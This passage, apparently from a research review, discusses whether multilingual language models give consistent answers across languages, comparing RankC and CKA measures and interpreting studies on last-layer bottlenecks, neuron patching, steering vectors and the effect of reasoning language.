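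Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, compared RankC with CKA layer by layer. They took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced only the subject with its name in another language, and had the model complete both versions. RankC compared the two versions' five most likely tokens from the whole vocabulary, and CKA compared their hidden states.

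In the larger of two Llama models, CKA rose until the middle layers, whereas consistency recovered from the middle layers onwards but met a bottleneck at the last one. Ai and colleagues suggest that similar representations may be necessary but not sufficient for consistent answers. The difference between the two measures supports the claim that similar representations are not sufficient. The evidence that they are necessary is weaker because, although languages unlike English scored low on both measures, a third factor such as training data could lower both.

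*Can you map it to English?* tests whether a model answers more consistently on the questions it represents more similarly across languages, but none of these three comparisons does. A fuller test would compute a profile score for the main concept in each question and a RankC value for its answers, then correlate the two scores across questions within one language pair. This would hold the amount of training text in each language constant, but it would still need to control for word frequency and translation quality.

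### How similar representations lead to different answers

Suppose the final hidden state has two numbers, and the model answers "yes" if the second is positive and "no" if it is negative. An English state of (10, 0.5) and a Swahili state of (10, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but give opposite answers. When the model is nearly undecided on a question, its answers are therefore likely to be inconsistent across languages, even if the hidden states are very similar.

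**Later layers.** A model may represent a question similarly in both languages at the middle layers but process it differently in later layers. Ai and colleagues found a last-layer bottleneck that fits this explanation. Both versions of their statements called for an English completion, so the drop can't come simply from having to answer in different languages. A Tamil name in the sentence may make Tamil tokens more likely, pushing English answers out of the top five.

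To test whether internal differences cause the inconsistency, Ai and colleagues copied the activity of selected neurons from the English run into the run with the foreign name. This raised consistency in the larger encoder and encoder-decoder models and in the smaller Llama, but had little effect on the larger Llama. Even where consistency rose, the result is hard to interpret, because copying enough of the English run will reproduce the English answer regardless of which neurons matter.

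Lim and colleagues estimated a constant shift between English and a second language by averaging, over 50 questions, the difference between the hidden states at the end of the English prompts and at the end of their translations. They then added a multiple of this vector to the hidden states while the model answered other questions in the second language. This made Gemma 2 2B's answers more accurate and more consistent with its English answers, while subtracting the vector did the opposite. Adding the vector helped larger models less, and in Qwen 2.5 32B it could make answers more consistent but less accurate.

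This evidence is causal, but it concerns the shift between languages, not the representation of any single concept. Ordering scores and centred profile scores ignore such a shift, so adding the vector can make a model's answers more or less consistent without changing either score at the layer where the researchers add it.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, each sentence it writes becomes input for the next. Li and colleagues found that changing the language of this reasoning changed the verdicts even when the story stayed the same. So a model may represent the story similarly in Chinese and English but still reach different verdicts if it writes different arguments in each language.

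Answers can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Liu and colleagues trained models to give translated responses similar relative likelihoods in two languages, which doesn't directly require similar hidden states. In one experiment with English and Swahili, training with English as the main reference raised RankC from 0.49 to 0.57 and Swahili accuracy by 4 points, while English accuracy hardly changed. With Swahili as the main reference, RankC rose to 0.60, but English accuracy fell by 12 points and Swahili accuracy barely improved.
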